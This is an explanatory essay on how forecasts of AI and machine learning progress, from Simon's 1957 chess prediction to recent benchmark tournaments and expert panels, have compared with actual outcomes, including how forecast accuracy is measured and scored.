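# How predictions of machine learning progress have compared with what happened

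## What it means for a prediction to be late

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which systems improve from data and experience, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) uses it. People have predicted the progress of AI since the 1950s. Researchers and company heads have made predictions in speeches and interviews, and more recently panels of forecasters have given probabilities in answer to precisely worded questions.

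Promises of thinking machines have run ahead of events for about seventy years. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, claimed that machines could already think, learn and create, and predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It took about forty. But recent AI systems have done better on tests than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the institute's 2022 tournament of 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts). In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated the scores AI systems would reach on written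 tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

This conflict comes partly from measurement. Whether a prediction was late depends on how people define the predicted event, and the definition alone can change the event's date by years or decades.

### Four dates for one prediction

Suppose someone predicts that machines will do a certain task by a certain year. Any of four dates could count as the arrival:

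1. First capability: a system does the task in a test or demonstration, whether or not anyone uses it for that.
2. Dependable product: people can buy a system that does the task reliably enough to use without constant checking.
3. Wide adoption: a large share of the people or firms with that task use such a system. How large a share is a matter of choice.
4. Effect on measured output: the change shows in official statistics or firms' accounts, for instance as more output per hour worked (productivity).

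The forecast gap is the difference between the predicted date and the actual one. An event is late if it comes after its predicted date and early if it comes before.

A single forecast can be too pessimistic about when a capability will arrive and too optimistic about when people can buy it. Imagine a forecaster in 1990 who wrote that computers would overtake the best human chess player in 2000. Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, three years earlier than forecast. But Deep Blue was a one-off machine with 32 processors, and IBM retired it to the Smithsonian museum in Washington after the match. Someone who had read the forecast as a promise of a product would have found it too optimistic, because Deep Blue was not for sale in 2000. Wider benefits followed gradually. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the upgrades made for the match led to better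 training tools for players in the years afterwards, and the challenger for the 2010 world title prepared on one of the company's supercomputers. Too few people earn their living from chess for the change to show up in national output statistics.

Simon distinguished capability from adoption, though people who quote him often do not. His best-known prediction, from 1960, was that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016) found that Simon went on to argue, on economic grounds, that people would keep the jobs in which the machines' advantage was smallest, such as manual work in rough surroundings and services that depend on meeting face to face. He expected employers to use machines for much less than the machines could do. Employment in 1980 is therefore not a test of his prediction, which was wrong by a wide margin about what machines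 could do by then.

### Kinds of forecast, and statements that resemble them

A forecast of a date says when an event will happen, and its gap is a number of years. A forecast of a level says how far some quantity will have moved by a fixed date, and its gap comes in the units of that quantity. The tournament of 2022 included the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. For 2024 the superforecasters' median was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50; the actual price was $7.50. (The superforecasters who were too cautious about AI were thus too hopeful about hydrogen, which tells against the idea that they are simply gloomy about technology.)

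In AI the level is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems used to compare systems. It can also be a time horizon, the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate such as 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To convert a gap in level into a gap in time, one must know the pace of progress. A benchmark score ten points higher than expected might represent three months of progress or three years.

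When a forecaster gives the probability of an event, a single outcome cannot prove the forecast right or wrong unless the probability was 0% or 100%. Measuring the gap between the forecast and the outcome requires a scoring rule, which is described below.

Other statements about the future look like forecasts but are goals or sales promises. The Deep Blue team's goal was to build a computer that could beat the best human chess player, and engineers can work towards a goal even if they think success is unlikely. A sales promise is a date that a company gives to customers or investors. The company benefits from their belief long before the date arrives, so the promise is weak evidence of what its engineers expected.

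People issue warnings to change what happens. Muehlhauser describes a 1984 panel discussion, held during great commercial excitement about AI, in which the researcher Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public. He feared that otherwise an "AI winter" would come, a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations. If they had all followed his advice and kept their funding, it would be unreasonable to count his warning as a failed prediction.

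Some predictions are plans, which predict an outcome on condition that someone carries them out. *AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013) treats the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the meeting that gave AI its name, as a prediction of this kind. The organisers thought that ten selected scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including language, in one summer. The paper judges the proposal very wrong, because all the tasks proved much harder than its wording implied. That seems fair to the spirit of the proposal, but its literal claim of a significant advance on at least one problem is too vague for anyone to say on which day it came true or failed.

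### The chess forecast, worked through

In a speech on 14 November 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would hold the world chess title within ten years, unless the rules kept computers out (text reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The deadline was November 1967. Deep Blue won its match by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after the speech.

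Simon predicted a wait of 10 years and the event took 39.5, so the forecast gap is 29.5 years. The event also took about four times as long as he predicted. These two measures can rank forecasts differently. If he had predicted 40 years and the event had taken 69.5, the gap would still be 29.5 years, but the wait would be only 1.7 times as long as predicted, and most people would call that a much better forecast.

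The arithmetic depends on the 1997 match being the event Simon had in mind. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, pointed out that no major chess organisation had recognised the match as one for the world title. On a literal reading, the computer did not become champion, and the exception about the rules might void the forecast. The usual reading, that the forecast came true when a machine beat the best human player, is the sensible one, but it departs from the literal wording.

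Simon's other three predictions for the same decade are harder to date. He expected a computer to discover and prove an important theorem, a computer to write music that critics would value, and psychologists to state most of their theories in terms of computer programs. Sullivan could cite a program's 1996 proof of a problem posed by a mathematician in the 1930s, but the program had not discovered the theorem. Sullivan could not give a date for the prediction about psychology.

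Whether the match came late also depends on which forecast it is compared with. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. It reached Kasparov's level in 1997, the year he lost the match. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data and were predicting only two years ahead, while Simon had a handful of programs that could play rudimentary chess. The result still shocked some of the people who knew chess best. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had commented on the match for the audience in New York, wrote in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that he had expected Kasparov to win quite easily.

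When the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon where his chess prediction had appeared in print, Simon replied that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Armstrong and his co-authors give a good reason to disregard such verdicts, favourable or not. People revise their memories of what they predicted, so only the words written at the time should count.

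### Scoring a probability

The usual score for probabilities comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Glenn Brier, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its common form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

$N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who gives every event a 50% probability scores 0.25.

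A forecast of 10% for an event that happens scores $(0.10 - 1)^2 = 0.81$. If the event had not happened, the forecast would have scored $(0.10 - 0)^2 = 0.01$. Treated as single forecasts, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad gold scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. Brier's original version adds the squared error on the event not happening. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that this doubles every score for a yes-or-no event, so the 0.81 becomes 1.62. Two published scores are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same version.

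Brier wanted a rule that forecasters could not improve on by shading their answers. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is $p$ but writes down $f$. By the forecaster's own lights the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $f$, so it is best to write $f = p$, and exaggerating raises the average penalty by $(f-p)^2$.

A bad score on one question is weak evidence against a forecaster, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A forecaster who says 10% on ten questions and sees one of the events happen scores 0.81 on that question but averages 0.09 over all ten, which is very good. The average over many questions is therefore a better measure. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, calculated this average for the short-term milestones in a survey of machine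 learning researchers and got 0.21, only modestly better than answering 50% throughout. By his count, the researchers had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. Moving all their dates later or sooner by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, so he found no general tendency to predict milestones too early or too late, although he had to use his own judgement on whether some had been reached.

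### Forecasts that are still open

The same researchers gave 2056 as their median date for human-level AI. This is an open forecast, a prediction whose final gap is unknown because the event has not happened yet. Open forecasts make up much of the record. In its first review of the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 69 of 111 AI questions had a clear answer by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

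Leaving out forecasts of events that have not happened yet usually makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. Suppose that in 2010 someone predicted that five events would happen in 2020. Three happened in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and the other two still have not happened in 2026. The first three were one year late on average. The other two are already at least six years late, and including them raises the average to at least three years and growing. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they record those patients as having survived at least until then.

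Counting open forecasts as failures is no better, because it treats events that haven't happened yet as if they never will. A critic doing this in 1996 would have recorded Simon's chess forecast as false. A year later it was thirty years late, which is still a bad error, but one of timing.

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) tried to distinguish late predictions from wrong ones when he reviewed a hundred innovations that two futurists had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. His panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the scale had separate grades for "Not Yet" and "Oops: just wrong". But Albright then averaged the judges' grades, which made "Not Yet" count as halfway between right and wrong.

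When the predicted dates are still in the future, the distortion is in the opposite direction, because only the events that happened early can be scored. The olympiad question, for example, asked for the year of the first gold, so if AI systems had fallen short in July 2025, it would have stayed open and added nothing to the record. A question about a benchmark score on a fixed date can be scored on that date however fast or slow progress has been. The tournament's benchmark results are therefore better evidence than the gold medal that forecasters underestimated AI, though they are less spectacular.

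### Four readings of the record

People draw at least four lessons from how past predictions turned out. Some say that AI researchers and companies habitually give dates that are too early, and that a prudent listener should add years to them. Others conclude from benchmark scores that measured progress comes sooner than careful forecasters expect. A third group cites Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and concludes that revolutions arrive late and end up larger than anyone predicted. Some economists and computer scientists expect AI to spread no faster than electricity or computers did, however quickly its capabilities grow.

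These views use different dates to judge whether a prediction was late, so some of them are compatible. Systems could keep first reaching benchmark scores earlier than predicted, while adoption and effects on measured output take decades. The sharper disagreements are over how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a dependable product, how soon use affects measured output, and whether long-run effects exceed the predictions.

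## The view that AI is habitually promised too early

The advice to add years to any predicted date for AI draws mainly on promises researchers made between 1956 and about 1990, when the field went through two booms. During the first, several of its founders expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades. During the second, companies and governments spent heavily on software for narrow commercial tasks. Disappointment and funding cuts followed both booms.

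### The founders' dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, made a series of forecasts, which Muehlhauser traced to the original texts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 as the year when machines would take on the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved sixteen years later in the eight years since his previous guess. The last range ended in 2004, more than twenty years ago, and the forecast has not yet come true.

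Marvin Minsky, who co-organised the Dartmouth conference, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he meant by the mid-1990s. Simon's forecasts from the same period had shorter deadlines, such as ten years for a computer to win the world chess title. The roboticist Hans Moravec later claimed that John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy knew as much about AI as anyone alive, so their errors are stronger evidence that AI is habitually promised too early than a journalist's would be.

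### Why success on small problems did not carry over

Early programs proved theorems, played draughts and moved blocks on a simulated table. Researchers chose these small problems partly because computers were weak, and many expected the same methods to handle larger ones later. A 1982 article in *Fortune* magazine, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating a simple system that works as the beginning of a practical machine with real intelligence.

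The second step failed because of combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program has ten choices at each step. Finding a five-step plan means searching 100,000 sequences, which takes a tenth of a second on a computer that checks a million per second. Finding a twenty-step plan means searching $10^{20}$ sequences, which takes the same computer about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further ahead in the same time.

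The British mathematician James Lighthill thought that failure to recognise this was the general cause of the field's disappointments. He wrote the main part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, after two months of reading and correspondence. He found that programs did well when programmers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one kind of problem. A chess program looked a few moves ahead and judged the resulting positions by a formula people had worked out from experience of the game. Such knowledge kept the search short but was useless for recognising speech or stacking blocks, so success on one problem gave researchers little help with the next.

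In the early 1970s Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could converse in English about blocks on a simulated table, revived some researchers' optimism. Lighthill admired the work but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were only just enough for slow conversation about this one tiny world. Respected scientists were writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence might come in the 1980s, and machines more intelligent than humans by 2000. He agreed with those who thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and they were right. His predictions about narrow tasks were less accurate. He wrote that recognizing handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but computers now do it routinely.

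Lighthill was an outsider, and people in the field objected. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, replied in the same volume that basic research on the mechanisms of intelligence had clear aims of its own. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, remarked that Lighthill claimed no previous knowledge of the subject and referred to no specific papers. The British academic establishment still lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. This first AI winter was uneven. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher cited by Muehlhauser, remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years because the promise of applications kept money coming in from governments and industry.

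*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a RAND Corporation report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, attacked the founders' optimism eight years before Lighthill. Dreyfus argued that people choose a chess move or understand an ambiguous sentence by seeing what is relevant and ignoring the rest without examining it, rather than by working through possibilities under explicit rules. He expected programs that could not pick out what was relevant in this way to manage simple problems and then stall. Muehlhauser had expected little from a critique by a philosopher of Dreyfus's school, but after reading it, he judged that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

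Dreyfus was careless about the scope of his argument. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as other passages make clear, he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time. Today's systems also run on digital computers, but they learn from examples what is relevant. His critique explains why the forecasts of the 1960s failed, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts that rest on other methods.

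### Expert systems and the second winter

During the 1970s many researchers gave up on general problem-solving and turned to expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists to one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemicals firm DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 more in development. During the 1980s, according to the textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

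Insiders disagreed about how long this could last. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 panel where Drew McDermott warned of an AI winter. He said "some" already used the phrase, though people often credit the panel with coining it. In his worst case for the next five years, the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles would not work, the Japanese project would fail and companies would lose interest. He thought even a milder version was unlikely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected government funding to hold up and probably increase.

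Roger Schank of Yale University was gloomier. Ten years earlier, when a colleague told him that he was promising too much, he had answered that he could probably do it all in ten years, but now he doubted that he could do it in fifty. Someone in the audience then asked for examples, other than R1, of expert systems from the past five years that were succeeding in daily operation. John McDermott, the panellist who had developed R1, named several, but he did not know how much their owners used them or how much the systems saved.

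Much of the worst case happened. A 2014 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists the 1987 collapse of the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many AI programs ran. In 1988 the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI. The original goals of the Fifth Generation project quietly disappeared in the 1990s.

### Always about twenty years away

According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this against 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. The most common predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and these made up 34 of the 95 (36%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern,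 so later forecasters were putting AI about as far ahead as earlier forecasters who had been wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's data did not support the more cynical theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's own explanation was that experts judge well when they get quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait that long to find out, and many of the forecasters offered no model that anyone could check in the meantime. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished hard work from insight. Project managers can often estimate how long a known kind of work will take, but mathematicians rarely try to say when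 someone will solve a famous problem, because they do not know what idea is missing. Many forecasters calculated when computers would match the brain in speed or size and assumed, without argument, that no new ideas would be needed.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The authors had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached a date. A prediction counted as "expert" if it rested on expert authority, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both authors accepted the correction. Armstrong then compared forecasters by profession, with these results:

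| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but people who had chosen to work on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that the case against expert timelines holds without the faulty comparison, because experts contradict one another, many past predictions have failed and people rarely become skilled at this kind of task. Those are reasonable grounds for distrusting any single date, but they do not show that the dates are too early.

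Forecasts that always put AI the same number of years away can be too early, right or too late, depending on when they are made. Suppose that people say "twenty years from now" every year, and that AI arrives in 2050. The forecast made in 1965 is 65 years too early, the one made in 2030 is right, and the one made in 2045 is fifteen years too late. Such forecasts contain no information about when AI will arrive, and a listener who always adds thirty years to them will eventually be too pessimistic.

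A constant distance can even be reasonable. If AI depends on a discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, the expected wait does not shrink as time passes. A yearly chance of 3.4% gives even odds of success within twenty years, and someone who believed in that figure in 1956 could have repeated the same forecast every year. The probability of 56 years without success, up to the date of the paper, would have been

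$$(1-0.034)^{56} \approx 0.14,$$

which is bad luck but not absurdly bad. However, a forecaster who was unsure of the yearly chance should have lowered it as the years went by, and predicted a longer wait each time. Good did this in 1970, when his distance rose from 16 years to 24.

### How typical the optimists were

The case so far depends on a small number of quotations, and some of them are weaker evidence than they appear. The most extreme comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article's author, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the Stanford robot Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. The article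 is too unreliable for the quotation to count as evidence. Minsky recalled in the 1990s that he had shared McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could trace that estimate back only to the late 1970s, so it may not describe what either man believed in 1970.

Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon's twenty-year prediction of 1960 was about human-level AI, since Simon expected people to keep many jobs. This defence is less convincing, because Simon was relying on comparative advantage, the economic principle that it is most productive to give each worker the tasks at which they are relatively best. Under that principle, people still have work even if machines can do everything.

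In the second boom, companies bought expert systems hoping for savings on narrow tasks, and some got them, but they were disappointed by how few tasks suited the technology. That disappointment is relevant to how quickly AI becomes a product, but it is not another failed forecast of human-level AI. The collection that Muehlhauser reviewed, an edited version of the one Armstrong and Sotala had used, contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extended trends in computer power.

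The collection is a poor sample. About 70% of its forecasts come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who searched for predictions worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, and they may have collected the ones that were easiest for them to find. Since more than a third of the forecasts come from Kruel's interviews, the collection is also weak evidence that the distance stayed the same over sixty years.

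A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. Asked when computers would reach adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that (the shares exceed 100% because of rounding). About a quarter thus agreed with Simon's twenty-year timetable. Good's and Minsky's dates, by then 20 to 25 years off, were at the early end of the middle group. The famous optimists were a minority, at least by 1972, when the first disappointments had probably made many of their colleagues more cautious.

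But the survey also supports the view that people in AI promise too early. Although the typical researcher was more cautious than Simon, 59% of respondents expected human-level computers by 2022, and none existed by then.

Some prominent people were sceptical from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a human. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Muehlhauser found no other early AI scientist who was clearly as doubtful as Shannon. Most papers from the period contain no prediction about how fast the field would move.

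### Which forecasts people publish and remember

Many published forecasts of AI can prove too early even if researchers have no general tendency to optimism. Someone who expects AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write about it, while someone who expects it in eighty usually writes about something else, and someone who thinks it impossible gives no date to record. Suppose a hundred researchers' expectations are spread evenly from 1 to 100 years, and AI arrives after 50. As a group they are about right, but if only the ten with the shortest expectations publish, all ten published forecasts will be at least forty years too early.

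Selection also happens earlier, when people choose their careers, because those who believe that AI is near are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that voluntary public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than survey answers do, and that groups selected for optimism are early by around two decades. Both figures are guesses, but Armstrong's comparison by profession fits the second.

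Later writers then select again by retelling the boldest failures. People still repeat the quotation in *Life*, although Minsky denied it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* lists the general overconfidence of experts among its lessons, but its evidence is five case studies of famous predictions, and cautious predictions rarely become famous.

The failure rate is also less informative than it seems. All 15 expired predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had failed, but they would have failed whether human-level AI was one year away in 2012 or a hundred. Until human-level AI exists, forecasts of its arrival can only be shown to be too early.

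The pressures to give early dates in public are as strong now as they were in 1960, so there is good reason to add years to a date that an enthusiast or a company head volunteers. Dates from anonymous surveys need a smaller correction, though the survey answers from 1972 suggest that they need some.

The argument that today's forecasts will fail as the old ones did assumes that today's forecasters are making the same mistake. Forecasters in the 1960s extrapolated from programs whose knowledge people had written in by hand, one small problem at a time. People who extrapolate from benchmark scores today may be repeating the first-step fallacy. Because current systems work differently from those that failed in the 1960s, one has to check how they perform outside their tests to find out.

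## The view that measured progress comes sooner than forecasters expect

Since 2021 several groups have collected forecasts of how well AI systems would score on particular tests by fixed dates. On tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, the systems have usually done better than forecasters expected, in some cases reaching a score years before the predicted date. Results are more mixed on a wider list of tasks that includes games and housework.

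### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that his research group had compiled. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The third tested whether a system could recognise actions in video, and the fourth whether it could still recognise pictures altered to fool it. Forecasters gave probabilities for the best score on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

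When the forecasters answered, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Their central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but Google's language model Minerva reached 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, where the best system scored about 68%. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress on video was somewhat faster than they expected, and progress on altered pictures somewhat slower.

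Google published the MATH result on the day the question closed. The best earlier score was about 7%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had also predicted a score just over 50% for June 2025. Even with a day's delay, AI systems would have reached roughly that level three years early.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range the forecasters could give, which made some of them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but he was fairly sure it would not have covered the MATH result. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, who worked without this limit. The actual MATH result of 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. In 2021, Steinhardt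 had thought the Hypermind forecasters were expecting too much progress.

Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his predictions for the following June, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above his median. The combined forecast on Metaculus was about as good as his. The Hypermind forecasters' predictions for MMLU were far too low for the second year in a row, although they had a month's more information than Steinhardt.

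### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022, and 38 of its questions had known answers by mid-2025. The institute published the average probabilities each group had given the AI results. In the Brier scores below, each result counts as a single yes-or-no event.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
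|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The 0.25 earned by always answering 50% is too strict a standard here, because the institute picked out these events once it knew the results. Suppose that $u$ is the probability a forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. If the forecaster is well calibrated, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the expected score is

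$$\int_0^1 (1-u)^2\,du = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Both groups did worse than a third, and the superforecasters did much worse. Still, all four results came from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

Although the experts did better on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them and the superforecasters about equally accurate over the 38 questions. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology. For 2024, the superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

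Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

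### The expert panel and a better year

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions at regular intervals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the experts' forecasts fell far short of the claims of AI company heads that superintelligence was imminent. The experts also disagreed widely with one another.

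In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score AI models would get on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

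However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and three different problems in total. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also concerns the highest score that any model reaches, so a lucky run by a single model can raise the result. The experts were probably too cautious, but this is weaker evidence of that than a five-year lead suggests.

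In 2026 the panel also forecast the time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the more often quoted 50%. These forecasts, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), will show how well the panel predicts progress on tasks longer than contest problems.

Another group of forecasters did much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* review compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results:

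| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

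The respondents' forecasts were far too low only on Cybench. They missed by less on OSWorld and were too high on SWE-bench Verified. Most respondents had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Many were probably sympathetic to the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI soon automates its own development. Some also had help from an announcement, made while the survey was still open, that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%.

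People who expect rapid progress can thus be about right on benchmarks while more typical experts' forecasts are too low. Even this group expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to repeat the exercise, which will help distinguish skill from luck.

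### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

The contests described so far used tests that suit language models. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about a wider range of tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. The researchers estimated when each of 32 milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Levermore scored the answers in 2023 and found no general bias towards early or late dates.

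The errors in his table balanced because language and coding had moved faster than the researchers expected, while games and robotics had moved more slowly. By his cut-off, five and a half years after the survey, AI systems had reached four of the eight milestones with median forecast dates up to then, including winning at poker and answering factual questions better than experts. They had missed StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, and learning Atari games from twenty minutes of play. But they had reached six other milestones ahead of the median date, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs.

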